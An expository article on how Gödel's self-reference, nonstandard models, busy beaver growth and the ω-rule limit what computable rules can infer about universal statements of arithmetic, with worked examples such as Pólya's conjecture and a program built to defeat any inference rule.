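# Gödel-style self-reference as a limit on computable inference about universal statements

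## What is a computable rule for inferring universal statements?

A universal statement attributes a property to every member of some collection, such as "every emerald is green" or "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes." People often come to believe such statements by checking cases. Philosophers call the step from "all the checked ones" to "all" enumerative induction, and they have argued since David Hume in the eighteenth century over what, if anything, justifies it. Mathematical logic adds a different difficulty. In 1931 Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence of arithmetic that is in effect about its own provability, and his technique exposes limits on computer programs as well as on systems of axioms. For any program that draws strong enough universal conclusions from finitely many cases, one can construct a sentence, or a sequence of data, that refers to the program and on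 which its conclusions fail.

What counts as "strong enough" depends on the task set for the program. No program can permanently accept every true universal statement of arithmetic without also accepting false ones, but a program of about three lines can come to accept every true one if it is allowed to retract its answers.

One reason to focus on programs comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, recount his two conditions for a theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be in some sense accessible. Putnam thought of such a theory as the design for a "learning machine". The two conditions are in tension because a language fit for science contains arithmetic, and arithmetic is rich enough to describe learning machines.

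### The consistency of Peano arithmetic

In arithmetic, a universal statement, or Π1 sentence, has the form "for every x, φ(x)", where a computer can check φ(x) for each number x. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, the claim above about even numbers and primes. It was still unproved in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report on an AI proof of a weaker version, in which each of the two summands need only have an odd number of prime factors. Because Goldbach's conjecture may still have an ordinary proof, it is more useful to consider a statement for which logicians know exactly what prevents a proof.

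Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. It consists of a few basic facts about zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, together with induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but recognising one is a mechanical task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. A computer can therefore check whether a given list of sentences is a proof from PA by checking that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic.

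PA is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, so PA is consistent exactly when it has no proof of 0 = 1. A code can turn this claim about proofs into a claim about numbers. Each symbol is given a number, say 1 for "0", 2 for the successor mark ′ (so that 0′ is the number one) and 3 for "=". These numbers become the exponents on successive primes, so the sentence 0 = 0′ becomes 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ × 7² = 13,230. Factorising 13,230 recovers the sentence. A proof is a list of sentences, and the same method turns the list of their codes into a single number. Other codes would work equally well, provided a machine can translate in both directions.

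Let C(x) abbreviate "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 from PA". The consistency of PA is the universal statement "for every x, C(x)". Any single case can be checked by calculation. For example, the number 2 raised to the power 13,230 codes the one-line list "0 = 1". That line is not an axiom of PA, so the list is not a proof, and C holds of this number. If PA is consistent, C holds of every number and PA proves each of C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove "for every x, C(x)". Nearly everyone accepts that PA is consistent, since its axioms seem plainly true of the ordinary numbers, and the arguments below assume that it is.

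The theorem concerns only what can be derived from PA's axioms; ordinary set theory easily proves that PA is consistent. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) adds that mathematicians also establish "for any natural number n, F(n)" by arguments whose separate proofs of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on do not all fit into any one finitely axiomatised part of PA, and that discussions of consistency have overlooked such reasoning. This bears on what should count as a proof of consistency, but the single sentence "for every x, C(x)" remains unprovable in PA.

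### Rules, and two things one would like of them

An inference rule here is a computable process that takes a statement "for every x, φ(x)" and the instances checked so far, and returns either a verdict or a probability. A process is computable if some program can carry it out, however slowly, so none of the limits below come from a shortage of computing time.

The rule needs both the statement and the tally of cases as inputs, because the same tally supports some statements far better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of passengers on a bus. Finding one passenger who is travelling north more or less settles that they all are, but finding several whose birthdays fall on prime-numbered dates, such as the 7th or the 13th, does very little to show that all the passengers' birthdays do.

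The instances may come from outside, as when an instrument prints a stream of zeros and ones, or they may be facts of arithmetic. The program can check arithmetic instances itself, so its output depends only on the statement and on how far it has checked.

For rules that return probabilities, two further requirements look hard to deny. Under the no-lowering rule, a confirmed instance never lowers the probability of the universal statement. Under the convergence rule, this probability tends to 1 as confirmed instances accumulate without exception.

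A small example satisfies both. Suppose an instrument prints ones and zeros. Before seeing any evidence, a reasoner assigns probability 1/2 to "every digit is 1" and 1/2 to "the digits are fair coin tosses". This assignment is the reasoner's prior. After n ones in a row, the probability that every digit is 1 equals 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ), which is 2/3 after one digit, 8/9 after three and 1024/1025 after ten.

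The no-lowering rule applies only to a reasoner who learns that φ(n) holds and nothing else. Someone who learns that a certain man is 2.9 metres tall has found an instance of "every man is under three metres", but should trust the generalisation less than before. This doesn't violate the rule, because the person has learned the man's height and not just that it is under three metres.

### What checking can settle

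The arithmetical hierarchy ranks statements by how many times "for all" and "there is" alternate at the front. In statements at the bottom level, every "for all" and "there is" ranges only up to a stated bound, so a computer can check them. A Σ1 sentence has the form "there is an x such that φ(x)", where x is unbounded and φ(x) is a bottom-level statement. A Π1 sentence has "for every x" in front instead. Negating either kind gives the other. For example, "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA" is Σ1 because it negates the Π1 sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA".

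A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", where ψ is checkable. The Collatz conjecture has this form. It concerns the path produced by starting with a positive whole number and repeatedly halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The conjecture is that every starting number x reaches 1 after some number of steps y. Evans (2026), in *Collatz’s Fiendish Conjecture*, groups it with Goldbach's as "easy to state, hard to prove". A finite search through pairs of primes would be enough to confirm a counterexample to Goldbach, but following a Collatz path that climbed forever would never confirm a counterexample, since at every stage the path might still come down.

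PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If "there is an x such that φ(x)" is true, then a finite calculation shows that some particular number n has the property, and PA's axioms are enough to reproduce that calculation line by line. So PA refutes every false universal statement, because a false one has a counterexample, and the existence of a counterexample is a true Σ1 sentence. But PA does not prove every true universal statement. A proof that PA can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture would show that the conjecture is true, since PA would refute it if it were false.

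The same ranking applies to sets and functions, based on the formulas that define them. The Δ1 sets and functions, which can be defined by both a Σ1 formula and a Π1 formula, are exactly the computable ones. The Δ2 ones are limit computable, which means a program can produce a sequence of guesses that settles on the right value, but no program can tell in general when the guesses have settled.

### Sentences that refer to a rule

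Because an inference rule R is a program, a sentence of arithmetic can describe what R does. Coding turns "R accepts the sentence with code y after n checks" into a relation between numbers that a computer can test, so "R never accepts the sentence with code y" is a universal statement. The diagonal lemma then provides a sentence that describes how R treats that same sentence.

The lemma is this. For every formula A(y) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that PA proves

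D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the code number of D. In other words, whatever property of sentences arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the statement that it has that property itself.

The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives it, uses a single operation: take a formula with a free variable x and put a particular number in place of x. This is mechanical, so arithmetic can express the corresponding relation between codes. Nothing prevents the number that goes in from being the code of the formula itself. Let B(x) be the formula

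"putting the number x into the formula with code x gives a sentence with property A".

Let k be the code of B, and let D be the sentence B(k). Then D holds exactly when substituting k into the formula with code k gives a sentence with property A. That formula is B, and the substitution gives B(k), which is D. So D holds exactly when D has property A. PA proves this equivalence because the argument relies only on the result of one specific substitution, which PA can verify.

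Self-reference alone does not make a sentence undecidable; that depends on the property the sentence ascribes to its own code. Under the prime-power code above, the first symbol of a sentence always contributes at least one factor of 2, so every code is even. Let A(y) be "y is even". The lemma yields a sentence D provably equivalent to "the code of D is even", which is true and provable. With "odd" in place of "even", the sentence is false and refutable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the equivalence guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, and leaves open whether they mean the same thing.

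Gödel constructed a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "G has no proof in PA". Suppose PA proved G. Some number would code the proof, and PA could verify that it does, so PA would also prove "G has a proof in PA", which is equivalent to the negation of G. PA would then be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved "for every x, C(x)", which states that PA is consistent, it would prove G. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

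### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

It may still seem puzzling that PA can prove each of C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on while leaving "for every x, C(x)" undecided, since those instances seem to cover every case.

A model of PA is any structure in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers form the standard model. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any sentence that PA does not prove is false in some model of PA. PA does not prove "for every x, C(x)", so this sentence is false in some model M. M must therefore contain an element c that satisfies the formula "codes a proof of 0 = 1". This c cannot be an ordinary number n, because PA proves C(n) and whatever PA proves holds in M. So M is a nonstandard model, which contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by elements larger than all of these, including c − 1, c and c + 1. The "proof" that c codes is not a finite list of sentences, so nobody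 could write it out.

No formula in PA's language separates the ordinary numbers in M from the rest, so the language provides no way to restrict PA to the ordinary numbers. Suppose some formula held of exactly the ordinary numbers. It would hold of 0, and it would hold of x + 1 whenever it held of x. By the induction axiom for that formula, it would then hold of everything in M, including c, which is not an ordinary number.

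This is a difficulty for a rule that works from checked instances. The checks C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on have the same results in the standard model and in M, and every theorem of PA holds in both, but "All" is true in the standard model and false in M.

### Probabilities for sentences

A rule that returns probabilities ought to respect logic to some degree. The usual standard is coherence, which Mercier and colleagues state in terms of provability. A function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent over PA if

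- P(φ) = 1 whenever PA proves φ, and
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

It follows that P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ), and that a sentence is never more probable than anything PA derives from it. If P(E) is above zero, a reasoner who learns E replaces P(φ) with the conditional probability P(φ and E)/P(E).

The no-lowering rule now follows without a separate assumption. "For every x, φ(x)", or "all" for short, implies φ(n), so "all, and φ(n)" is equivalent to "all". Learning φ(n) therefore changes the probability of "all" from P(all) to P(all)/P(φ(n)). Since P(φ(n)) is at most 1, the probability of "all" never falls.

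The convergence rule does not follow from coherence over PA. A counterexample assigns weight 0.7 to the standard model and 0.3 to the nonstandard model M, and defines P(φ) as the total weight of the models in which φ holds. This P is coherent over PA. It gives each of C(0), C(1), C(2), ... probability 1, since they all hold in both models, but it gives "for every x, C(x)" probability 0.7, since that statement holds only in the standard model. Updating on a million checks means dividing 0.7 by 1, which leaves the probability unchanged. Excluding such assignments requires a separate assumption, the Gaifman condition, under which the probability of "for every x, φ(x)" equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that φ holds of all of 0, 1, ..., n.

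The no-lowering rule has a limitation. PA proves every true instance φ(n) of a universal statement, so a coherent P gives that instance probability 1 from the start, and checking it changes nothing. A real program finds theorems one after another, and its probabilities can change when it finds a new one. The division above does not show that they can only rise.

### Four demands on a rule

People who ask whether a program can infer "all" from its instances may have any of four things in mind, and the answers differ.

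Final acceptance is the strictest standard. A program accepts a universal statement after finitely many checks, can never withdraw its acceptance, and must never accept a false statement. If PA's axioms are true, a program that searches for proofs in PA and accepts a universal statement when it finds one meets this standard, but it never accepts the statement that PA is consistent. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that every program meeting this standard fails to accept some true universal statement.

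Under eventual belief, the program can revise its answers. It answers yes or no at every stage, and it succeeds on a statement if its answer is right from some stage onward. A program that answers yes until it finds a counterexample, and no from then on, succeeds on every universal statement of arithmetic, including the consistency of PA. However, an observer cannot tell in general whether the program's latest yes is final.

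One can also require that the probability of every true universal statement tend to 1. This requirement alone is just as easy to meet. A program can return 1 − 1/(n + 2) after n checks without a counterexample, and 0 once a counterexample appears. But these probabilities do not reflect the logical relations between statements. For example, "for every x equal to 10¹⁰⁰, the x-th decimal digit of π is even" and the same statement with "odd" cannot both be true. Yet neither has a counterexample in the first 10¹⁰⁰ checks, so the program comes to assign both a probability close to 1. The requirement becomes hard to meet when the probabilities must also be coherent across all sentences of arithmetic, even if only in the limit.

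A rule that only has to predict the next case well does not need to infer a universal statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to John Stuart Mill and Rudolf Carnap the view that such prediction is the primary form of induction, with the general statement a dispensable middle step. The demand is trivial for the consistency of PA, since the program can compute the next case. It is not trivial for a stream of digits from outside, where a rule can predict the next digit confidently without any confidence in the universal statement. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, gives probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to another 1 after n 1s in a row. This is 11/12 after ten 1s and approaches 1 as n grows. But the same prior gives probability 1/(n + 1) to a stream beginning with n 1s, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. So "every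 digit is 1" has probability 0 at the start, and no number of 1s will ever raise it.

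## Can a computable rule accept a universal statement for good after finitely many checks?

A computable rule can accept some universal statements for good after finitely many checks. Two polynomials of degree at most d that agree at d + 1 different numbers agree everywhere, so checking x = 0, 1 and 2 proves that (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 for every x. But no error-free computable rule can do this for every true universal statement. The proof takes an arbitrary rule and builds a program whose behaviour depends on what the rule concludes about that program.

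### A program that halts if the rule accepts

Let R be any computable rule that may permanently accept universal statements. It might count cases, favour simple statements, search for proofs or do all of these.

The statement given to R is "D never halts", where D is the program described below. It is a universal statement because it means "for every x, D is still running after x steps". A computer can check any single case by running D for x steps.

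1. It makes a copy of its own text.
2. From that text it forms the sentence "D never halts".
3. For n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it checks whether D is still running after n steps, then runs R on the sentence and the results so far.
4. If R accepts the sentence at any stage, D halts.

If R accepts "D never halts", then D halts and the statement is false. So if R never accepts a false statement, it never accepts this one. D then repeats step 3 forever, so "D never halts" is a true statement that R never accepts.

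A program can carry out step 1 without storing a full copy of its own text, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. In *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality* (2011), the computer scientist John Case compares such a program to a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror and copies its own wiring onto a board. A program can do this without a mirror by using the same substitution as the diagonal lemma. Let T be a program that takes a text t as input, writes out the program "t run on input t", and carries out steps 2 to 4 for that program. Let D be T run on T's own text. Then D writes out "T run on input T", which is D. The general result is Kleene's recursion theorem.

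Step 3 involves no endless loop either. Checking whether D is still running after n steps means simulating exactly n steps, which is a finite calculation even if those steps include the start of another simulation of D.

For example, suppose R accepts any statement that has passed a million checks. D is still running after a million steps, because it has not yet finished a million checks. If it restarts the simulation for each check, the checks alone take about 500 billion steps. "D never halts" therefore passes all million checks, so R accepts it and D halts. A rule that demands 10¹⁰⁰ checks fails in the same way, but later.

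### Giving the rule more freedom

The argument assumes that R is computable, that it never makes a mistake, that its acceptances are final, and that it must deal with every universal statement. Dropping any one of these assumptions changes what is possible.

The finality of R's acceptance matters because D halts only after R accepts. A rule that can withdraw its verdicts can withdraw its acceptance as soon as D halts.

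The same construction applies if R is allowed a few mistakes, as people are when they accept a statement once its probability passes 0.99, because this is still a computable rule for final acceptance if a program computes the probabilities. Take the earlier prior, split evenly between "every digit is 1" and fair coin tosses, and let the n-th digit be 1 if D is still running after n steps. The probability that every digit is 1 is 64/65 after six digits, or about 0.985, and 128/129 after seven, or about 0.992. At that point the rule accepts "D never halts", and D halts. Raising the threshold to 0.999999 only postpones this to the twentieth digit. A different prior might keep the probability of "D never halts" below the threshold forever, but then the sentence is true and the rule never accepts it.

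Someone who accepts statements at 0.99 expects to be wrong occasionally, and nothing so far shows that the errors would be common. But a rule that accepts every true universal statement must also accept infinitely many false ones. If it accepted only finitely many, some program would apply the same rule but refuse the false statements on a built-in list, even if nobody knew which program it was. That program would accept exactly the true universal statements, which the argument about D rules out. By the same reasoning, a rule that never errs must miss infinitely many truths, since otherwise a program could include a list of the missing ones and accept them too.

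Computability matters because D has to run R. There is a function that gives the right answer for every universal statement, but no program computes it. Letting R toss coins does not help, because D can go through all possible results of the first n tosses, for larger and larger n, and halt once more than half of them lead R to accept "D never halts". If R accepts that sentence with probability above 1/2, D halts and the sentence is false. Otherwise the sentence is true, and R accepts it at most half the time. Case relies on the more general result that a deterministic program can compute the expected output of a randomized program, provided the random source has computable probabilities.

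The last assumption is that R must deal with every universal statement. For narrower classes, such as polynomial identities, some rules accept every true statement and no false ones. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger published an algorithm that decides every sentence in another such class, those that mention addition but not multiplication. But "D never halts" belongs to neither class.

### Gödel's first theorem as a special case

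The argument yields Gödel's first incompleteness theorem when R goes through all possible proofs from PA and accepts a universal statement once it finds a proof of it. D then halts exactly if PA proves "D never halts". If PA did prove this, D would halt, and PA would also prove that D halts, so PA would be inconsistent, as with Gödel's sentence G. So if PA is consistent, "D never halts" is true but PA does not prove it. If PA also proves no false Σ1 sentences, it cannot prove "D halts" either, so PA does not decide whether D halts.

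Like the argument about D, Gödel's theorem applies even if R uses no axioms or logic, because any rule that never errs can be turned into a theory by adding to PA every statement the rule accepts. A computer can recognise the new axioms if each one comes with a record of the run in which R accepted it. The new axioms are true because R never errs, so if PA's axioms are also true, everything the theory proves is true. So however cleverly a program checks cases, if it never errs, a suitable choice of extra axioms would prove every statement it accepts for good.

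Although R cannot accept that D never halts, people can see that it never does if they know that R never errs. Someone who knows this can write a better rule, R₂, that accepts "D never halts" in addition to everything R accepts. But R₂ cannot accept that its own counterpart of D, the program D₂, never halts. Going from R to R₂ takes no special human insight, because, as Case notes, the step from a set of axioms to its Gödel sentence is algorithmic.

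The difficulty is knowing which rules never err. No program can list all such rules and no others. If one could, each true universal statement would be accepted by some rule on the list, such as the one that accepts only that statement. Running all the listed rules in parallel would then accept every true universal statement and no false one, which the argument about D shows is impossible.

### How late the first counterexample can come

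A rule could also check more cases for longer statements. For any length L, there are only finitely many false universal statements, and each has a first counterexample. Let B(L) be the largest of these first counterexamples. Anyone who knew B(L) could settle every universal statement of length L by checking the cases up to B(L).

But no computable function f is at least as large as B at every length. If there were one, a program could check each statement of length L up to f(L) and accept it if no counterexample had appeared. It would then accept every true statement and no false one.

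A second argument shows how fast such a bound must grow. It uses Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó asked which machine with n rules runs longest from a blank tape, among those that eventually halt (Quanta Magazine, 2025). He called this machine the busy beaver, and BB(n) is the number of steps it takes.

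Let f be any computable function from whole numbers to whole numbers. We can assume that f never decreases, because otherwise we can replace f(n) by f(0) + f(1) + ... + f(n), which is at least as large. For each n, we can build a machine from two parts. The first part uses n rules to write the number n on the tape. The second part doubles that number, computes f(2n), counts down from f(2n) to zero and halts. It needs a fixed number of rules, c, whatever n is. The whole machine has n + c rules and runs for more than f(2n) steps, so BB(n + c) is greater than f(2n). When n is at least c, 2n is at least n + c, so f(2n) is at least f(n + c). Therefore BB(n + c) is greater than f(n + c), which means BB is larger than f at every number from 2c onward.

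This carries over to universal statements because "this machine never halts" means that for every x, the machine has not halted by step x. A program can write out this statement from the machine's table. If the machine halts after s steps, the first counterexample is x = s. A computable bound on first counterexamples would therefore give a computable bound on BB, which does not exist.

The growth appears in very small machines. The longest-running five-rule machine that halts does so after 47,176,870 steps. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, researchers found it in 1989 but only proved in 2024 that no other five-rule machine runs longer before halting. With six rules, the record machine runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps before it halts. The number 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. 10↑↑10↑↑8 is a tower of tens whose height is 10↑↑8, and 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8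 is a tower of tens whose height is 10↑↑10↑↑8. The machine's table fits in 41 characters, and the claim that it never halts is false.

Ordinary arithmetic also has late counterexamples. Consider the statement "for every y above 0, 60y² + 1 is not a perfect square." It fails at y = 4, since 961 is 31². With 62 in place of 60, it fails at y = 8, since 3,969 is 63². With 61, it holds for every y up to 226,153,979 and fails at 226,153,980, where 61y² + 1 is the square of 1,766,319,049. The three statements have the same length. A classical theorem guarantees a counterexample for every multiplier that is not a perfect square, so mathematicians can know that these statements are false without finding the counterexamples.

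George Pólya's conjecture of 1919 seemed more plausible. It says that for every n from 2 onward, at least as many of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors as have an even number. Repeated factors count separately, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three, and 1 counts as even because it has none. Up to 10 there are five of each kind: 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 are odd, and 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 are even. According to MathWorld's *Pólya Conjecture*, C. B. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, R. Sherman Lehman found an explicit counterexample, 906,180,359, in 1960, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest, 906,150,257, in 1980. A rule that accepted the conjecture after 900 million successful checks would have been wrong.

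Haselgrove's proof did not identify a number at which the conjecture fails. It also covered a related sum studied by Pál Turán, in which each number k contributes 1/k if it has an even number of prime factors and −1/k if it has an odd number. Haselgrove showed that this sum is sometimes negative, but nobody knew where it first becomes negative until *Sign changes in sums of the Liouville function* (2007) reported the result of a large computation, almost fifty years later. In both cases mathematicians had proved the universal statement false before anyone found a counterexample by checking.

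### Are the unreachable statements artificial?

Pólya's conjecture was false, and a program that ran long enough would have refuted it. The argument about D instead concerns a *true* statement that a rule can never accept. The only example so far is a sentence constructed to defeat the rule. A mathematician might reasonably ask whether this ever happens to a statement of independent interest.

Case thinks it does. He regards proofs by self-reference as "harbingers of natural examples", partly because a self-referential argument is such a simple reason for something to be true that there may well be other, more natural reasons. He also points out that, after Gödel's self-referential sentence, logicians found unprovable statements that mathematicians might have come up with anyway.

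Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington published the best known of these in 1977. Suppose every pair of numbers from 1 to N is coloured either red or blue. If N is large enough, there is always a set of at least m numbers whose pairs all have the same colour, and whose size is at least its smallest number. The full statement covers groups of any fixed size, not just pairs, and any number of colours. It is true and provable in ordinary set theory, but not in PA. However, it has the form "for all choices of group size, number of colours and m, there is an N", which makes it a Π2 sentence. It therefore supports Case's view of incompleteness in general better than it supports the claim that natural *universal* statements are out of reach.

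The consistency of a theory is a universal statement, and logicians cared about it before they knew it was unprovable. The most important case is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), whose axioms are strong enough for almost all of mathematics. A Turing machine can search through every proof from ZF and halt if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this.

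Such machines can be small. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists record sizes of 7,910 rules in May 2016, 432 in August 2025 and 215 in October 2026. The 2016 machine, by Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson, was based on a different statement. A similar machine for New Foundations, a set theory weaker than ZF, has 192 rules, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026).

These machines also limit which busy beaver numbers ZF can determine, an observation the wiki credits to Oscar Cunningham. If ZF proved that BB(215) equals its correct value b, it could also verify, by a finite though unimaginably long calculation, that the 215-rule machine does not halt within b steps. ZF could then conclude that the machine never halts, and so that ZF itself is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. A correct bound on how far to check can therefore be as unprovable in ZF as the consistency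 of ZF itself.

The 215-rule machine may still seem artificial, because people designed it to search for contradictions. A better test would be a machine that nobody designed. In 2024, researchers working through all the six-rule machines found one, now called Antihydra, whose halting depends on a problem resembling the Collatz conjecture, as BusyBeaverWiki explains. "Antihydra never halts" is a universal statement of a few dozen characters. It is unresolved, but nobody has shown that ZF leaves it undecided. Aaronson once conjectured that ZF fails to determine BB(20) and that PA fails to determine BB(10). More recently, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he wondered whether ZF might already fail at n = 7, 8 or 9. These figures are guesses, and the smallest n at which ZF fails has only been proven to lie between 6 and 215, inclusive.

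The other side can point out that ordinary problems often do get solved. Researchers have been steadily settling six-rule machines. They settled 65 in August 2026, leaving fewer than 1,000 undecided, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis is a much more famous case. In the version that Aaronson (2026) gives for general readers in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, it says that the number of primes up to n differs by at most roughly √n from what one would expect if each integer x above 1 had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. With explicit constants filled in, this is a universal statement. Bernhard Riemann called the hypothesis "very probable" in 1859 but had no proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released one, produced with AI models, as 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof. Pólya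 had noticed in 1919 that the hypothesis would follow from his own conjecture, a universal statement that turned out to be false.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because any conjecture that people have proved must be provable. An ordinary universal statement that no accepted axioms could prove would remain open and look like any other hard problem. Showing that PA leaves it undecided would also show that it is true, as it would for Goldbach's conjecture.

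However, the theorem does not imply that any conjecture mathematicians care about is impossible to settle. They have posed only finitely many, and for any finite list of universal statements there is a program that accepts exactly the true ones, because it can contain the right answers. Every true universal statement that anyone ever finds interesting may have a proof from ZF.

Even then, accepting those proofs would depend on a statement of the supposedly artificial kind. A theory at least as strong as PA refutes every false universal statement, so if the theory is consistent, every universal statement it proves is true. To trust the theory about universal statements, one therefore has to grant exactly its consistency, which the theory itself cannot prove. For example, several programs verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean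 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but that guarantee is itself relative to set theory.

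## Can a rule infer the universal statement from proofs of all its instances?

If PA is consistent, it proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and every other instance of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", but not the universal statement. An obvious remedy is to add the missing step to logic as a new rule:

from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ..., infer "for every x, φ(x)".

The ω-rule infers a universal statement from proofs of all its instances. The ω stands for the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. Because the premises cover every instance, no counterexample can turn up later. For each number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA, so one application of the ω-rule proves that PA is consistent.

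### The ω-rule proves every truth of arithmetic

Added to PA, the ω-rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic, however many times "for all" and "there is" alternate in it. Frittaion (2021), in *Completeness of the primitive recursive ω-rule*, calls this "almost trivial". The argument starts by rewriting the sentence so that "not" applies only to equations, and then works up from simpler sentences to more complicated ones:

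- A true equation between particular numbers, or a true denial of one, has a proof by calculation.
- If "A and B" is true, then A and B both have proofs, which together prove it. If "A or B" is true, a proof of whichever part is true will do.
- If "there is an x such that φ(x)" is true, then φ(n) is true for some number n, and a proof of φ(n) proves the sentence.
- If "for every x, φ(x)" is true, then every φ(n) is true and has a proof, and the ω-rule combines these proofs.

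A true Π2 sentence such as "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)" needs the ω-rule only once, because PA already proves each instance. If "for every z" comes after these two quantifiers, each instance may need the ω-rule too, and the proof then has infinitely many branches that each split into infinitely many more.

The ω-rule preserves truth when the variables range over the ordinary numbers. It fails in the nonstandard model M, so using it amounts to assuming that only the ordinary numbers exist, an assumption that the axioms of PA cannot express.

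None of this contradicts Gödel's first theorem, which concerns rules that a computer can apply. A proof by the ω-rule has infinitely many lines, so no person or program can finish writing it down. *An introduction to Lorenzen's "Algebraic and logistic investigations on free lattices" (1951)* (2017) states that the ω-rule "does not fit into a formal system". Using the rule means giving up the assumption that a proof is a finite object that a machine can check. The Gaifman condition is the analogous condition for probabilities, since it ties the probability of a universal statement to its instances taken together.

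The set of theorems of PA with the ω-rule is not only uncomputable but also undefinable in arithmetic. These theorems are exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences. If one did, the diagonal lemma would provide a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". The set of theorems therefore lies beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

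### Hilbert's rule of 1931

According to *A note on restriction rules* (2023), the ω-rule first appeared in a paper by David Hilbert. This is surprising, because Hilbert wanted to avoid reasoning about infinite objects. Zach explains in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026) that Hilbert's main aim was to prove classical mathematics consistent by finitary methods, that is, by elementary reasoning about concrete objects such as strings of symbols.

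Hilbert published two versions of his rule in 1931. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018), the rule lets one adopt "for every x, A(x)" as a new axiom once finitary proofs have established all the instances. In one paper A had to be free of quantifiers, so that each instance could be checked by calculation, while in the other A could be any formula. According to *Lorenzen's proof of consistency for elementary number theory* (2020), Hilbert meant the restricted version to make arithmetic complete and the unrestricted one to justify the law of excluded middle, by which either every number has a given property or some number lacks it.

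Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays suggested a more general rule in a letter to Gödel in January 1931, and noted that it would make the induction axioms unnecessary. Given φ(0) and "if φ(x), then φ(x + 1)", one can derive φ(n) in n steps for each number n. The ω-rule then yields "for every x, φ(x)", but proofs that use it are infinite.

Hilbert nevertheless called his rule finite. Since nobody can go through infinitely many proofs, a finitary version has to rely on a single argument that covers all the instances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, modern accounts place finitary reasoning within PA. If so, the rule adds nothing to PA when the argument shows that every A(n) is *true*, because PA can reproduce the argument and so already proves "for every x, A(x)". The rule may add something when the argument shows only that PA *proves* every A(n).

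### One proof in place of infinitely many

The rule of uniform reflection allows one to conclude "for every x, φ(x)" if PA proves "for every n, PA proves φ(n)". The premise is a single theorem with a finite proof, so a computer can apply the rule.

This rule is enough to prove that PA is consistent. If a number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a finite calculation shows this, and PA can reproduce the calculation, so PA proves C(n). If n does code a proof of 0 = 1, then PA is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including C(n). This argument does not assume that PA is consistent, and it uses only elementary facts about proofs, so PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves "for every n, PA proves C(n)", and the rule gives "for every x, C(x)". PA on its own lacks the step from "PA proves C(n)" to C(n).

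The same argument works for any formula φ. For all numbers n and p, PA proves "if p codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". If p codes such a proof, then PA proves φ(n), and if it does not, PA can verify that it does not. Since PA can carry out this argument too, the rule gives "for every x, if PA proves φ(x), then φ(x)". Logicians usually state uniform reflection in this form, with one axiom for each formula φ.

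Accepting reflection for a theory takes more trust in the theory than believing it is consistent. Let N be PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, N is consistent if PA is. But N proves that PA is inconsistent, so it also proves that N is inconsistent and that every sentence is provable in N. Applying the rule to N therefore gives 0 = 1. The rule is safe for PA because PA's axioms are true, so whatever PA proves about provability is correct.

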